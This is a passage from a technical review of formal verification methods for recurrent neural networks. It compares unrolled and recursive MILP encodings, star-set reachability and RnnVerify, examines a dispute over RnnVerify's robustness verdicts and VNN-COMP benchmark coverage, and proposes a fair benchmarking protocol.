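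Hosseini and colleagues do not say which form of unrolling they timed, although in the 2019 work that choice changed run times by up to a factor of a thousand. The 2019 method covers only a single recurrent layer and a deterministic environment, so they must have extended or rewritten it. They added precomputed bounds only to the recursive encoding, and unrolling might have got past five steps with the same bounds.

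They report that the bounds give a speed-up of "around an order of magnitude" at larger time steps. Their table shows a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.3 times from four to nine steps and 3.5 to 4 times at ten steps. The speed-up reaches ten times or more only for the seven claims that bound propagation settled without a search.

Some of the variation in these factors is probably due to chance. If the implementation maximises, as the published RMILP algorithm does, the solver receives the same problem for all three limits, and the three run times differ only by chance. At nine steps with bounds, these times range from 235 to 476 seconds. A factor below two in a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that the bounds help, although the version with bounds was faster in all 30 pairs.

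Run time still grows exponentially with the number of steps in both recursive versions. Between five and ten steps, it nearly doubled with each step for the recursive encoding alone and grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 per step for the version with bounds. At those rates, the recursive encoding alone would reach the time limit at 13 or 14 steps, and the version with bounds at about 17 or 18.

Hosseini and colleagues found almost exponential growth in a multi-agent test too, where two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units, try to cover a set of landmarks. One claim is that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other is that it keeps returning to one. (The printed formulas appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, the stronger claim holds and the weaker one, which follows from it, fails.)

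### Speaker recognition: stars against unrolling

Tran and colleagues took their networks and inputs from the RnnVerify experiments of Jacoby and colleagues. The networks assign each input to one of 20 speakers. Each of the 25 inputs is a random vector of 40 numbers repeated at every step, not a recording of speech. An attacker may change every number at every step by up to 0.01.

On a small network with one hidden layer, exact star sets were on average about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps. Tran and colleagues ran both on an eight-core desktop computer. They list the results for exact stars by input, from which one can calculate the means:

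| Steps | Inputs not robust, of 25 | Mean time | Slowest input | Verdict for input 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.015 s | 0.06 s | robust |
| 10 | 9 | 0.13 s | 1.21 s | not robust |
| 15 | 6 | 1.3 s | 19.17 s | robust |
| 20 | 12 | 24.8 s | 377.53 s | not robust |

Two inputs account for 87% of the total run time at 20 steps, so the mean is far above the median of 0.18 seconds. The slowest, input 24, needed 4,181 stars. The tenfold advantage over RNSVerify therefore depends heavily on a few hard inputs, and a different set of 25 could give a very different factor.

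The two tools also do different amounts of work, because exact stars produce the full set of counterexamples while RNSVerify stops at one. Tran and colleagues give RNSVerify's times but not its verdicts, so it is unclear whether the two tools solved the same problem.

### Why a verdict can change back

Input 14 is robust at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 or 20. The method is exact and the output set for this input is a single star at all four lengths, so approximation cannot explain the pattern. Input 15 follows the same pattern, input 2 fails only at 10 steps, and input 8 fails only at 5.

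One reason is that Tran and colleagues, like Jacoby and colleagues and the NNV tutorial, determine the correct label separately for each length. A small disturbance can reverse the order of two close scores. At a greater length, the gap between the scores may be wide again, possibly with a different label scoring highest.

The one-unit network h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t) can reproduce the whole pattern. Every input is 1, with changes of up to 0.01, so h_t lies within 0.01t of t. The network has three labels, with scores 10.05, h_t and 2h_t − 20.1.

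| T | Range of h_T | Label on the unchanged input | Can another label win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | [4.95, 5.05] | A (10.05) | no |
| 10 | [9.9, 10.1] | A (10.05) | yes, B at h = 10.1 |
| 15 | [14.85, 15.15] | B (h) | no |
| 20 | [19.8, 20.2] | B (h) | yes, C at h = 20.2 |

Every ReLU is stable here, so the analysis is exact and needs no search. Someone who wants a guarantee for a particular label should fix that label across all lengths. The result at 15 steps would then be a failure for label A.

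### The dispute over RnnVerify

On the same small network, Jacoby and colleagues reported that RnnVerify and RNSVerify proved every query, for all 25 inputs and all lengths from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues reported counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. For input 1, they showed that label 10 can overtake the expected label 1. Their approximate method returned "unknown" for the cases their exact method found not robust, as it should. They also ran RnnVerify with permitted changes of 1 instead of 0.01, and it still proved all 25 inputs robust.

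The two groups defined robustness differently. Jacoby and colleagues asked only whether the label with the second-highest score can overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues asked whether any of the other 19 can. Both results are correct if, for each of the 12 inputs, some lower-ranked label can win but the runner-up cannot. That is possible for one input but would be surprising for all 12, because the runner-up's score starts closest to the top score. The test with changes of 1 makes this explanation even less likely.

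RNSVerify, which is exact and doesn't use invariants, gave the same verdicts as RnnVerify. If those verdicts are wrong, the cause may be an input both tools shared, such as the converted network or the query, rather than the invariant method.

No reply or correction appears to have followed. The latest listed revision of the paper by Jacoby and colleagues dates from August 2020, almost three years before the challenge. Running the network on a counterexample for each of the 12 inputs and checking which label scores highest would easily settle the question. If the runner-up scores highest for any input, RnnVerify's verdict for that input is wrong. Until someone does this, RnnVerify's results on the small network are weak evidence of robustness, and its speed on those queries is hard to interpret.

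### Relaxed stars against RnnVerify

Tran and colleagues also compared RnnVerify with their approximate method on six larger networks. Their abstract describes the approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster, but the results at 20 steps are mixed. In this table, "tight" stands for a relaxation factor of 0% and "estimated" for one of 100%, at which the method uses only quick estimates of the units' ranges. Each cell gives the number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, and the mean time:

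| Recurrent layers | RnnVerify | Stars, tight | Stars, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25, 4.98 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25, 8.31 s | 9, 91.68 s | 6, 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12, 150.75 s | 25, 0.13 s | 24, 0.05 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15, 14.07 s | 18, 14.28 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| 4 and 4 | 8, 2.61 s | 21, 509.02 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2, 14.37 s | 17, 10.60 s | 9, 0.07 s |

On the network with two layers of two units, tight stars were 11 times slower than RnnVerify and proved 16 fewer inputs. With two layers of four units, they were 195 times slower but proved 13 more inputs. The claimed speedup of up to 5,000 times comes from a network with a single layer of four units at 15 steps, where RnnVerify averaged 177 seconds and the estimated-star method averaged 0.04 seconds. As before, the numbers of proofs may not be comparable, because the star method has to rule out 19 labels and RnnVerify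 only one.

A partial relaxation can take longer and prove fewer inputs. On a network with two layers of four units, run for 15 time steps, tight stars took 70 seconds and proved all 25 inputs. When half the ranges were estimated, the method took 114 seconds and proved 17. Estimated ranges probably make more units look unstable, which enlarges the later linear programs.

Tran and colleagues also write that RnnVerify proved 2,191 of the 2,850 queries, but their tables add up to 1,918, one fewer than Jacoby and colleagues reported. With the corrected total, tight stars proved about 28% more queries than RnnVerify, rather than the 12.5% more stated in the text, and estimated stars proved 3% more, rather than 9.7% fewer.

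### How far the times can be compared

RnnVerify was timed on two different computers, which allows a rare check on how much the hardware affects run time. Jacoby and colleagues ran it on a six-core server processor with 3 GB of memory, and Tran and colleagues ran it on their desktop. At 20 steps, it proved the same number of inputs on both machines for each of the six networks, but the desktop was 1.7 to 5 times as fast, depending on the network. No single factor therefore converts times from one machine to the other.

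The setups differ even more across the three experiments. The pendulum times were measured on a laptop, and the lander times on a 16-core workstation with a later version of Gurobi. The star method solves many small linear programs instead of one large mixed-integer program. The pendulum times also include only the solver's work. A difference in run time between, say, eight steps of the pendulum and eight steps of the lander would therefore reflect the agents and computers more than the encodings.

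All the networks are small, with at most 64 recurrent units, and use only ReLUs. Ryou and colleagues point out that the 2019 mixed-integer method does not cover LSTMs, so these run times do not show how any of the exact methods would perform on the recurrent networks common in speech recognition.

### Competitions and file formats

A public competition could supply the missing common test, but the main one has concentrated on other kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Its overview gives the network type for 25 of them, and none is recurrent. The overview omits five newer benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise controller and one named smart_turn_multimodal, and some of these could use recurrent networks.

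Several of the 25 do concern time. One estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over several time steps, but its networks are convolutional and each accepts a window of fixed size. Another tests safety certificates for controllers by combining the controller and one step of the environment in a single network and checking whether that step can leave the safe set. This is an inductive-invariant check for controllers without memory, and it needs no sequence length.

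α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which came first, third and fifth in the 2026 competition, all support recurrent networks, according to their developers. The lack of recurrent benchmarks is therefore not due to a lack of tools, but it means the competition results don't show how well these tools handle recurrent networks.

VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, has moved closer to supporting recurrent networks. Version 1.0 could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, lets a file declare several networks and use nonlinear operations. One could therefore try to write a recurrent query as T copies of a one-step network, with equations that set each copy's incoming hidden state equal to the previous copy's output. But such a file would fix T, and Ladner and colleagues describe no feature that leaves the number of steps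 open.

The competition's rules for disagreements would also be useful for recurrent networks. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the original network on that input with fixed software. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and a violation that depends on a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output cannot count against another tool's proof. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Under these rules, running a small network 12 times would have settled the dispute over RnnVerify.

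### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the encoding, the same code should generate both versions from one description of a single time step. They would then share the ReLU constraints, the approximation of the environment and the bounds on every unit, and differ only in whether they encode the earlier hidden states again for each later action. With only one time step, the two versions should be identical, so if their run times still differ by more than chance, as they did in the Lunar Lander test, something other than the encoding is affecting the result.

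Both cases need the same solver version, number of threads, settings and time limit, and the same task, either searching for a violation or maximising. Each program should run several times with different random seeds, because the spread in the lander times suggests that single runs can differ by a factor of two.

The test should report run times for true and false claims separately, because the pendulum results suggest that an encoding can be much faster at finding counterexamples but only slightly faster at proving true claims. Computing the exact maximum and then setting one limit just above it and another just below is a practical way to get both kinds of claim. Limits far from the maximum would mostly test the bounds.

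Each encoding should be run both with and without bounds, to separate the effect of the bounds from that of the encoding. Hosseini and colleagues gave bounds only to RMILP, so the missing case is unrolling with the same bounds. The reported time should include computing the bounds and constructing the program. The number of binary variables left after the solver's own simplifications would show whether the solver has already removed the repeated states.

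Finally, the comparison should include Input on Start, Input on Demand and the plain chain of copies that shares its hidden states, in both open and closed loops. The chain and the recursive encoding are the same in an open loop, so their run times there should differ only by chance. Comparing them provides a control at every length, not only at one step.
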